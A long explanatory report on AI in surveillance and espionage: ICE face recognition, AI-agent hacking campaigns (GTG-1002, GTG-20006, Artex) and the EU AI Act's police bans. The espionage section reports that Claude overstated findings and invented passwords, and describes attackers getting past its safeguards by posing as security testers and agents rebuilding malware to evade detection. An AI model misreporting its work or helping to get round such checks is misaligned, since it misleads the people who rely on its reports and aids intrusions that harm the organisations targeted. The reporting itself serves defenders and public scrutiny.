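Agents have also used face recognition on Americans protesting against them. Federal records that Bloomberg News reviewed show agents retrieving images while detaining both suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters, though the number of protesters scanned is unknown. In Minnesota, the ACLU has sued over stops without suspicion, warrantless arrests and racial profiling, and its complaint also covers the use of face recognition.

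A lawsuit in Maine concerns observers who watch and record ICE operations. Court records from the case show how ICE's data on a person can reach CBP's border screening systems, according to *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026). An entry an agent makes after a street encounter could therefore affect how officers treat that person on their next trip abroad. The records are good evidence that this route exists, but weaker evidence of how often agents use it.

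Both apps can be used on citizens without modification. A face search works the same way on a citizen with a camera as on someone with a deportation order, and Palantir's case management system already includes citizens under criminal investigation.

### The government's case

ICE sent more than 100 officers to Oregon and made more than 1,100 arrests there between September 2025 and March 2026. Lyons defends such large operations as a result of Oregon law, which bars state and local authorities from using their resources for immigration enforcement. In OPB's *Portland immigration operation spanned months, included 100 ICE agents* (2026), Lyons argues that these operations would be less necessary if places like Portland cooperated.

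Without that cooperation, officers have to find people at home, at work or in the street, and more accurate addresses should mean fewer visits to the wrong home. A face scan could also help a citizen who isn't carrying documents, if it persuades agents to let them go. London's mayor defended handheld scans with a similar argument. Judging this argument for US enforcement would require data on how many people agents released because of a scan and how many they detained because of one.

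DHS also promises human oversight of ELITE's output, and the user guide tells officers to do their "due diligence" on each person before acting. Palantir describes itself as a data processor that plays no active part in what its customers do with their information, and says each contract includes legal and technical guardrails.

These safeguards are reasonable when ICE is looking for a particular person it already has grounds to deport. They are much less convincing for how officers used the tools in Woodburn, where they chose a place first and looked for grounds afterwards. The officers had instructions to check, but they also had a target of eight arrests a day.

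### Privacy reviews, secrecy and Congress

Mobile Fortify is classed as high-impact, a stricter category that does not include ELITE. According to the January inventory, ICE was using the app before it had completed an AI impact assessment, set up monitoring for privacy violations or created a way for people to appeal. The White House memo required agencies to stop using high-impact systems that did not meet the minimum standards by April 2026.

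Under a separate privacy rule, DHS first carries out a short review, called a threshold analysis, to decide whether a new system that collects personal data needs a full privacy impact assessment. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight* describes the app's threshold analysis as too weak to withstand sustained scrutiny from Congress or the courts. ICE has used the app without the full assessment, which would have to explain the risks of keeping citizens' photographs for 15 years.

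ELITE may also conflict with the law on matching records between agencies. Where that law applies, it requires a formal agreement and gives people notice and a chance to correct their data before an agency acts against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no sign that ICE had notified the people it targeted, but they consider it unsettled whether ELITE counts as a "matching program". The law protects citizens and lawful permanent residents, including naturalised citizens on the map, but not many of the people ICE is looking for.

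Members of Congress have had little power to compel answers from ICE. A group of senators wrote to the agency about Mobile Fortify. Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (2026) describes a "shadow hearing" on ICE's technology that two House members, Delia Ramirez and Hank Johnson, held on 15 July 2026. The organisers of these unofficial hearings cannot force anyone to testify.

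Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, is suing ICE and DHS to obtain their communications with Palantir, along with the contracts, training material and agreements with other agencies, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*. In Oregon, Kasubhai has ordered ICE to hand over documents it had withheld as sensitive to law enforcement, and has allowed further questions about data missing from JB's records.

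## Hacking for espionage by AI agents

Foreign intelligence services often have to break into computers to get what they want, and skilled hackers are scarce. Since 2025, AI agents have done much of the hacking for Chinese and Russian groups, and they also sort what the groups steal.

### The stages of an intrusion

Hackers first choose a target and survey it to learn which of its computers face the internet and what software they run. Then they look for a way in, such as a flaw the owner has not fixed or an employee who will give a password to a convincing impostor. The first computer they enter rarely holds what they want, so they collect more passwords and move through the network until they reach a useful mailbox or database. They copy the data, which someone then has to read, and often leave themselves a way back in.

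Software automated parts of hacking long ago, and scanners can check thousands of machines for known flaws unsupervised. Skilled people did the work that varied between networks, such as fitting an attack to a particular flaw, understanding an unfamiliar system and deciding what to try after a failure. Reading what they stole took other skills, since someone who can break into a ministry's mail server may not know the ministry's language. Spies also have to be more patient than most thieves, because they usually want to stay in the network undetected for months.

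An AI agent suits the middle stages well. They consist of many small steps, and the result of each one determines the next.

### Thirty targets and a handful of successes

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the first detailed public account of AI agents hacking for espionage. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code to try to hack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal put the number at no more than four.

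The hackers had built a program that split each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude at once. The program kept a record of progress, so an intrusion could resume days later or pass to another operator. Most of the tools Claude used were ordinary security-testing software that anyone can download. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as legitimate security testers.

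| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Almost nothing | Whom to attack |
| Survey and entry | Mapped the network, found flaws, prepared and tested an attack | Whether to go ahead with the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
| Theft | Searched databases and sorted the results by value | What to take and keep |

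Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based the figure on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, but does not explain how it turned these into a percentage. Two examples in the report allow a rough check. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and the operator's part took 5 to 20 minutes. People therefore accounted for only about 3 to 5% of the working time in these examples. Anthropic's estimate leaves them 10 to 20% of the work across the whole campaign, which presumably includes choosing targets and checking results.

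Neither figure seems to include the work of building the program. They also measure effort rather than control, and people still decided whom to attack and what to steal.

### Invented passwords and missing evidence

Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The hackers therefore had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A false password is easy to catch because it fails at the first attempt, but a false claim that a document is important may mislead whoever relies on it for much longer.

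Outside researchers soon questioned Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than other users, who get refusals and invented answers. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, saw little new in the attackers' methods. Others complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that let other defenders look for the same intruders.

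Anthropic had already conceded part of this in its report, which described the off-the-shelf tools and the false findings. The company also corrected its public summary from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. Anthropic had shared information with the authorities, other companies and some of the targets, so a few outsiders could check parts of the story, but the public could not.

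The report offers no public evidence for the 80 to 90% figure or the attribution to the Chinese state, so the doubts are strongest on those two points. There is less reason to doubt that agents can do such work, because within a year American agencies and several security companies had seen other hackers use agents in much the same way.

### GTG-20006 and the drone makers

Anthropic gave more technical evidence in September 2026, in the report that also describes Chinese officials using Claude to monitor speech. The company named the malware used by a Russian-aligned group, GTG-20006, and published indicators of compromise. The group's behaviour matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One of GTG-20006's operators is a Russian speaker who calls himself "JackPoterz".

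The campaign took place sometime between December 2025 and August 2026, the period Anthropic's cases cover. Its targets included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations, including those the group only surveyed or planned to attack, though CyberScoop wrote that the campaign "hit" that many.

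Several of the thefts succeeded. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two drone component makers, and took mail records from at least eight organisations in a separate operation. It also stole the software kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was built, who supplied its parts and what the maker had not yet announced. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

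The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels to reach the phones and laptops of guests with ties to Ukraine. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026, which independently supports this part of Anthropic's account.

AI helped GTG-20006 at every stage, but the most significant change was in how the group hid its programs. Security companies normally study a malicious program and update their products to detect it, and the attacker then has to pay programmers to write another. GTG-20006 used agents that watched for these detections and rebuilt the program until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic argues that this shifts the cost back to defenders, and that attackers can now, "at least in theory", rebuild programs faster than defenders can respond.

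### How much of the gap has closed

Anthropic concludes more broadly that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded states and individuals. Its other cases partly support this. Chinese-speaking operators, some of them undergraduates, had Claude search network equipment software around the clock, and in one month Claude found more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all the work of copying 2,100 digital access passes from more than 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours.

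Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how often an individual now matches a state. The word "possible" also matters in the students' case, because Claude had often exaggerated its findings in 2025. The criminals needed speed and volume, and their victims were bound to find out because the criminals lived by extortion. An individual with Claude would still lack much of what GTG-20006 had: spyware for Windows, Android and iPhones, access to hotel networks, and a government with a use for drone designs.

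It is therefore safer to say that the gap has narrowed than that it has collapsed. AI has probably narrowed it more for breaking into systems than for staying hidden or knowing whom to spy on. But investigators have lost a useful clue, because a skilful intrusion no longer points to a state, and this matters for the breaches at American agencies in November 2026.

### Artex

GTG-1002 had to build its own program around Claude. In July 2026, a Chinese engineer published a similar program, Artex, for anyone to download. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compares the AI model to a car's engine and a program like Artex to the chassis and wheels. Artex's user types a goal in ordinary language, and its agents turn it into commands.

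Artex has no model of its own. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), it can connect to Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and several others, but attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones. An attacker banned by Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore keep using Artex with another company's model.

The developer said he had meant Artex for authorised security tests. He denied responsibility for other people's crimes and withdrew the code in October, as Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. Copies, modified versions and a paid edition already existed by then. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control panels publicly visible on the internet, and the FBI thinks the real number is much higher.

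The FBI reports that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) finds that the groups it lists use Artex to speed up work they already did. These groups include Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group blamed for breaking into American telephone companies in 2024. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) relays a CrowdStrike finding that one China-connected group used Artex against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries in Latin America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. That is about seven times as many targets as GTG-1002 had a year earlier, though CrowdStrike's figure counts attacks rather than successful break-ins.

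### The CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department

On 4 December 2026, The New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that hackers tied to China had most likely used Artex to break into systems at three US government agencies. The agencies have confirmed much less, according to YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of AI breach of CIA, FBI and USDA* (2026).

| System | Officially confirmed | From unnamed sources |
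|---|---|---|
| A system for analysing public information, used by the CIA and other spy agencies | An intrusion into an unclassified system | Hackers exposed some unclassified data, and the incident is over |
| National Crime Information Center, the FBI's database for police across the country | Nothing | The FBI was investigating an apparent breach |
| Agriculture Department | A cyber threat forced farm payment applications offline | China-linked hackers probably got in with Artex |

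*US agency breaches raise alarm* (Pavithran) reports that an American official told the Associated Press no classified information was involved in the breaches. It also notes that the FBI's alert on Artex did not link Artex to the breaches or to China.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian government networks. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" involving Artex and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. It does not name the victims or culprits. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

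According to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026), officials thought AI had probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. It is still unclear how far the hackers got or whether they took anything sensitive. Officials have not said whether the hackers work for China's Ministry of State Security, its army or a private contractor.

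Officials cited three kinds of evidence for China's involvement: the use of Artex, the choice of targets and other forensic details. Each supports that conclusion only if it fits Chinese hackers better than other suspects. The use of Artex is weak evidence, because Microsoft has seen two Chinese state groups, two North Korean ones and two criminal gangs use it.

SpyCloud, a Texan security company, added that activity on a server the hackers apparently rented matched the working day in China. But the hours would also roughly fit North Korea, which is an hour ahead of China, and Cambodia, where one of the gangs is based, which is an hour behind. The intelligence system is a more likely target for a spy service than for a gang, although the farm payments might also interest a thief. Attribution therefore depends mostly on the forensic details, which officials have not published.

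China rejected the accusation. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, said his government opposes "the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China" and called for international rules on AI and cybersecurity. In his published remarks, he did not address the individual breaches. The embassy had used similar language in August, when the US Justice Department corrected an announcement about a Chinese contractor whose tools had targeted the Senate and the Federal Reserve but had not breached them.

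Officials are now "more confident" in the attribution to China than they were in November. The attribution is plausible and they may have good evidence for it, but they have not published that evidence, so outsiders cannot test it.

### Reading what the hackers stole

Spies who hacked into computers used to copy far more than they could read, the same problem the Stasi had with wiretaps. In one of Anthropic's 2025 examples, Claude extracted a company's data, picked out what was proprietary and sorted it by intelligence value, and an operator then read a summary. GTG-20006 used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of data.

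If a group steals 300 gigabytes of data and only 1% of it is text, that text contains about 300 million words. At the reading speed and prices used earlier for intercepted messages, one analyst would need about ten years to read it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 could read it for $600.

More material is worth stealing when an AI model can do the first reading. An intelligence service with limited analyst time would steal a minister's emails and leave those of junior staff. With a model, it can take them all, and it can go back to material it stole years ago and never opened. The model may still exaggerate what it finds, as Claude did.

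### What an intrusion costs

Agents also make failure affordable. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, the average cost of a success is

*c* / *s*.

An intelligence service might accept a lower success rate from AI agents and attack many more organisations, because each success could cost less. Suppose, using invented dollar figures, that a team of specialists spends $20,000 per attempt and succeeds half the time, so each success costs $40,000. If agents succeed only once in eight attempts, roughly GTG-1002's rate, but each attempt costs $500, a success costs $4,000.

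Supervising an operation of this scale takes little of a person's time. In Anthropic's two examples, Claude worked 18 to 30 times as long as the operator. One person could therefore supervise about 20 intrusions at once, or fewer if the model's reported results needed a lot of checking.

The formula doesn't account for the consequences of getting caught. Seven failed attempts may alert seven organisations, and a spy who exposes a method may lose access elsewhere. Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive hacking company Twenty, describes this as trading stealth and depth for speed. The FBI finds that Artex produces noisy traffic that can set off alarms. An intelligence service will probably still use careful human hackers for the few targets where secrecy matters most, and use AI agents for the hundreds of targets it previously left alone.

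People also continue to choose those targets, according to Reyes (2026), in *FBI warns autonomous AI frameworks target government*.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Anthropic justifies releasing such capable models by arguing that the same abilities are crucial for defence, and it used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the GTG-1002 investigation. The argument has some merit because defenders can run agents on their own networks with full access and no need to hide, and can fix the vulnerabilities the agents find before an attack.

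CISA stresses that these AI tools change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques hackers use or the flaws they exploit. It therefore recommends conventional defenses: installing updates promptly, taking unnecessary systems off the internet, giving each account as little access as possible and watching for sudden bursts of activity. Meyers agrees that "we know how to defend against this stuff."

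An organisation that knows how to secure its systems can still be breached through a single gap. If it has 200 internet-facing systems, and each has an independent 1% chance of an unrepaired flaw that an agent can exploit, the probability of at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Reducing the chance to 0.1% per system lowers that probability to 18%. A human intruder with limited time might never try the one weak system among 200, but an agent can try them all. The FBI notes that Artex is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services.

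Attackers can also use a new tool the day they download it. Defenders who learn of a flaw still have to test the fix, schedule a time to take the system offline and sometimes persuade a supplier to act. AI helps both sides find flaws faster, but does less to shorten these delays. When an intrusion takes three hours, an alert read the next morning is of little use, so defenders may have to let software isolate computers without waiting for approval. The software will sometimes isolate computers that have not been compromised.

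*ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) reports that researchers have found security flaws in Artex itself. The 1,600 exposed control panels also suggest that many of its users are careless.

For now, attackers probably gain more against organisations with old systems and few security staff, while a large technology company may come close to keeping pace with them. Parts of the American government are in the weaker position. CISA has lost many employees to job cuts and has had no Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer and was not among the agencies that first got access to Mythos, Anthropic's model for vetted security organisations. By then,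 CISA's acting director had told staff that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people.

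## The European Union's ban on some uses of AI by police

British police scan faces in the street without a statute written for the purpose, whereas the European Union regulates the practice through its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act governs how companies and public bodies build and use AI, and Article 5 prohibits a short list of uses. The four bans that matter most for police cover identifying people live in public places, building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately, predicting whether someone will commit a crime from their profile alone, and inferring sensitive traits such as religion from someone's face or body. All four have applied since 2 February 2025.

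The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed only the ban on live identification. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a legal study of the negotiations, notes that the final Act contained more prohibitions than the Commission's draft, and says that data protection bodies and campaign groups played an important part in safeguarding rights.

The bans do not bind every member state equally. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the rules on police use of live identification, biometric categorisation and crime prediction rest on the EU's data protection powers, while the other bans rest on its single market powers. The police rules do not apply in Denmark, which has opted out of EU police and justice law, and they bind Ireland only where it has joined the relevant EU schemes.

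### Scraped faces, predicted crimes and inferred traits

The ban on scraping covers AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted collection of images from the internet or CCTV. Clearview AI built its product this way. "Untargeted" means taking whatever faces a program finds, so police may still collect online photographs of one suspect. It is less clear whether the ban covers a police force that only searches a database someone else has scraped, because it applies to systems that "create or expand" such databases.

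Police may not use AI to assess the risk that someone will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that the ban applies only when profiling is the exclusive basis. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linked to a crime. A developer could add one such fact to a profile and argue that the assessment is no longer based "solely" on profiling. The ban also generally does not cover forecasts of where burglaries will happen, provided they do not score individuals.

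A points system like Xinjiang's, which took points off people for their age, their beard or being Uyghur, might be legal under the AI Act, even though it seems to be exactly what this ban was written for. The Act's preamble excludes from its definition of AI any system that only follows rules written by people, and officials in Xinjiang seem to have chosen the weights by hand. In Europe, such a system would still breach laws against discrimination. The Act would ban it if a model had learned the weights from data.

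The fourth ban prohibits using biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to deduce a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. An exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data mentions "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read broadly, that phrase would exempt much of what police might want to do. Only judges can settle how far the exception goes, but the Commission issued guidelines on the bans in February 2025, and Freshfields, another law firm, reviewed them in a four-part series.

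### When police may search live

The Act's term for what London's vans do is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, without their taking part, by comparing them with a database. Police may not do this in "real time" in publicly accessible places, except where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The legal text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, allows:

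- a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in a serious crime.

For the last of these, the crime must be one of 16 types listed in an annex, which include murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking and armed robbery. It must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Ordinary burglary is not on the list, so it does not qualify even if its maximum sentence is longer than that.

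Even for a permitted purpose, police can search only if the member state has passed a law that allows such searches and sets detailed rules for them. A member state can allow fewer purposes than the Act does, or none. The police force must then assess the effect on people's fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Each use needs the approval of a judge or an independent authority, who must be satisfied that the search is necessary and limited in time, place and the people sought. In an urgent case police can start at once and register later, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete everything, including the results. Police must also notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority of each use, and they cannot take action that harms someone legally based only on a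 match.

If a child were abducted from a playground, police in a country that has passed the necessary law could load photographs of the child and a suspected kidnapper into cameras at nearby stations, and ask a judge for approval the next morning. Police in a country without such a law could not run the search at all. The software should also perform best in this kind of search, because the watchlist is so short. In the British laboratory test described earlier, it produced one false alert per 6,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000, or about one per 60 million comparisons. With two faces on the list, that would be one per 30 million passers-by, although an old photograph of a growing child would make a correct match less likely.

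A live search for the people at a peaceful demonstration, even a banned one, fits none of the three purposes, and neither does a live search for a protester who broke a window. But the law limits whom police may look for, and only indirectly whose faces they check. Police could still use live cameras at a march to find, say, a known terrorist suspect, and the cameras would scan every marcher.

### The same search a day later

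If police film a demonstration and search the footage the next day, Article 5 does not apply. The Act classes this as a "high-risk" use, which is legal subject to conditions.

| | Live search | Search of recorded footage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed, with conditions |
| Suspects police may look for | Those suspected of 16 types of serious crime | Those suspected or convicted of any criminal offence |
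| Approval | In advance, or requested within 24 hours if urgent | In advance or within 48 hours, but not needed for a first identification |
| National law passed for the purpose | Required | Not required by the AI Act |
| In force | Since February 2025 | From December 2027 |

The exemption for a first identification covers the most common case, in which police have a picture of an unknown person committing a crime and want a name. They need no approval for that search as long as objective facts link the person to the offence. The conditions still forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person. Until the conditions take effect, police must follow national law and a 2016 EU directive that permits the use of biometric data only where strictly necessary.

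One reason to treat live searches more strictly is that officers act on a match within minutes, with little chance to check it. Another is that people may stay away from a protest if they know that cameras may identify them on the spot. A search of recordings, by contrast, usually begins with a particular crime. For someone at a demonstration, though, the delay may make little difference. Moscow's police went to protesters' homes days after demonstrations and arrested Nikolay Glukhin a week after his metro journey.

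The boundary between live and retrospective searches also varies with the circumstances. The Act counts "limited short delays" as real time, and the Commission's guidelines treat a delay as significant once the person has probably left the scene. A search run two hours after filming could therefore count as live at an all-day festival but retrospective at a metro station.

### National security

The Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption holds whether the user is an intelligence service, a police force or a private contractor. A European equivalent of the NSA's voice search or Unit 8200's archive would be outside the Act.

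Governments that wanted this exclusion could point to the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state. The boundary between national security and police work is unclear, however. Article 5 treats preventing a terrorist attack as police work, since it lists the threat of one among the exceptions for police. But the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, gives terrorism as a standard example of a threat to national security. A government could therefore describe the same camera search as police work, which would require a judge's approval, or as national security, which would not.

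The word "exclusively" offers some protection. If a city buys a camera system for both ordinary policing and counter-terrorism, the system has to comply with the Act, but a security service can still use it for national security without following the police rules. Critics fear that a government could treat a protest movement as a national security matter. They can cite a 2020 judgment in a case brought by Privacy International, in which the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when Britain ordered phone companies to pass bulk data to its intelligence agencies, even though the government invoked national security. But that ruling was based on what the companies had to do, so it helps less against an agency that runs its own cameras and software. The European Convention on Human Rights still applies in either case, as it did to Britain's bulk interception.

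### Hungary's law against Pride

The hardest test of Article 5 so far came from Hungary. On 18 March 2025, its parliament passed amendments within 24 hours and without public consultation that banned assemblies depicting or promoting homosexuality or gender change. The ban relied on a 2021 law that Viktor Orbán's government presented as child protection. People who attended a banned event risked a fine of up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*, a chronology of legal developments. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) told the United Nations that the authorities could collect these fines as taxes and that people had no effective way to contest them.

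The amendments also let police use face recognition for every petty offence, including jaywalking. *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, by Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, describes how this appears to work. Police take a still picture, probably from their own video of the event, and send it to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. The institute's system converts the face into an embedding and compares it with a register built from photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences, along with criminal and asylum records. It returns codes for the five closest matches, and police decide which, if any, is the person in the picture.

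Police in London use facial recognition vans to look for people on a watchlist, but Hungary's database includes almost every adult. The Hungarian system also seems to return five candidates no matter how poor the picture is. Unless several of these are photographs of the same person, at least four must be wrong, and the officer who chooses among them determines whether an innocent person is identified.

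Lawyers for four rights groups argue that the law allows live identification and therefore breaches Article 5. Police can connect directly to the institute's system during a demonstration, so they could identify a marcher who is still there. Policing a petty offence counts as law enforcement, the lawyers say, because Hungarian law treats the offence much like a crime and the penalty is meant to punish. They add that none of the exceptions covers attending a march.

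The last step is the strongest, because no reading of the exceptions covers a €500 offence. The first step is weaker because it depends on what police do. The lawyers inferred the direct connection from the wording of the law. They had asked the police to confirm it but did not expect a satisfactory answer. If police only searched the footage afterwards, the argument about Article 5 would fail. The claim that a petty offence is in effect a criminal one could then help the police, since a retrospective search needs a link to a criminal offence. The lawyers' other objections, that the law violates the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly, do not depend on when police search the footage.

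The Commission saw the same problem, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in March 2025 that it would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law, heise online's *Pride parades* reported. But according to another statement, quoted in Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*, the plan's legality depended on whether police searched live or afterwards. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who monitors the Act, told Zsiros (2025), in *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*, that the plan broke the rules. Hungary's minister for EU affairs, János Bóka, denied that there was a Pride ban.

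Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, tried to avoid the ban by announcing Pride as a municipal event, but police prohibited that too, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). An estimated quarter of a million people marched anyway in June 2025, and police did not intervene, according to *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* (Robson, 2026). EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* reports that a smaller Pride in the city of Pécs also went ahead, although Hungary's highest court had upheld the ban on it. Observers saw face recognition vans at both events, according to ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*. The vans are evidence that police had the equipment there, but they do not show whether police tried to identify anyone.

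### After the change of government

In April 2026, Orbán lost an election to Péter Magyar, and on 21 April the Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors violated EU law. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against Karácsony and the organiser of Pécs Pride. Police let the 2026 Budapest Pride go ahead although the ban had not been repealed. Szabolcs Hegyi of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told Czene (2026), in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*, that police could have relied on the judgment but had not said they did. He suspected they had simply followed the new government, as they had the old one.

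On 13 October parliament removed the "propaganda" rules from the 2021 law, a vote that Brussels welcomed, according to Euronews' *Elfogadta a parlament az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (2026). Neither Meduza's *Hungary's parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ 'propaganda' restrictions* (2026) nor Robson mentions a repeal of the assembly ban or the wider face recognition powers. The assembly ban referred to the removed rules, so it may have little left to prohibit. The face recognition powers do not depend on those rules, so if parliament has not repealed them, Hungarian police can still run a face search over any petty offence, such as jaywalking.

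The Commission's court victory concerned the 2021 law and has not led to a ruling on face recognition. More than 40 organisations had asked the Commission to investigate a possible breach of the AI Act. A year after the Hungarian law passed, ECNL wrote that the use of face recognition in Hungary "remains unchallenged".

### Who enforces the bans, and what changed in 2026

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which otherwise check product safety, to enforce Article 5. For high-risk police systems, the authority must be the data protection authority or a body with similar independence. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for using a banned system, but each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. The Commission cannot fine a police force, but it can take the member state to the Court of Justice, a process that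 took years in the case of Hungary's 2021 law.

No authority appears to have announced a penalty against a police force under Article 5. European regulators have fined Clearview AI, but under older data protection law. The absence of penalties is weak evidence that police are complying, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a force ran a search live, and the force itself holds much of the evidence.

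In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which left the police bans unchanged. It added bans on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material, both of which apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The regulation also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. For the group of uses that includes police face searches, the start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

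The postponement matters more to protesters than the new bans do. In *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*, ECNL noted that searches of recorded footage were classed only as high-risk, but that rules for them were expected in 2026. In December 2026, those rules are still a year away.

### Too strict or too weak

The European Parliament voted in 2023 to ban live identification without exceptions, but national governments insisted on having some. Exceptions are easiest to justify when police are looking for a kidnapped child. Even with them, a force in the EU could not use live cameras, as London's Metropolitan Police does, to check whether a registered sex offender was obeying a court order or to look for a burglar. It also could not park a camera van on a busy high street on the grounds that crime there is high, since each search must target particular people. The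 law Britain is planning would allow far more than the EU's.

How much the ban reduces public safety is as uncertain as how many arrests London's cameras have added. The short list of crimes restricts police more than the need for a judge's approval does, since they can start an urgent search before getting approval.

AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, wants a comprehensive ban on biometric recognition in public. Its head of policy, Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann, said that events in Hungary must be "a wake-up call for the Commission". Groups that share this view worry that the exceptions give cities a reason to install cameras that can identify everyone. Once the cameras are in place, only the law prevents wider use. Moscow's network was used to find thieves and then protesters, which supports the concern that the purpose can easily change. But Hungary's government passed its law in a day despite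 Article 5, and a stricter article would not have stopped it without someone willing to enforce it.

A total ban on live searches would also have left Hungarian police free to identify marchers the next day. Limiting the offences for which police may search recordings would protect marchers better. Six Hungarian groups have proposed something similar, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). They asked the new government to restore the pre-March 2025 face recognition law, then consult the public on how serious an offence must be before police may use the technology at all.

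## US limits on domestic surveillance, in law and in AI contracts

US federal law limits surveillance mainly through rules on how agencies may obtain information. It has far fewer rules on what they may do with that information using software, and it has no list of prohibited police uses of AI like the one in the EU's AI Act. In 2026, Congress fought over the biggest exceptions to the rules on obtaining information, and the Pentagon disputed with Anthropic whether a supplier could add its own limits.

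### The warrant rule

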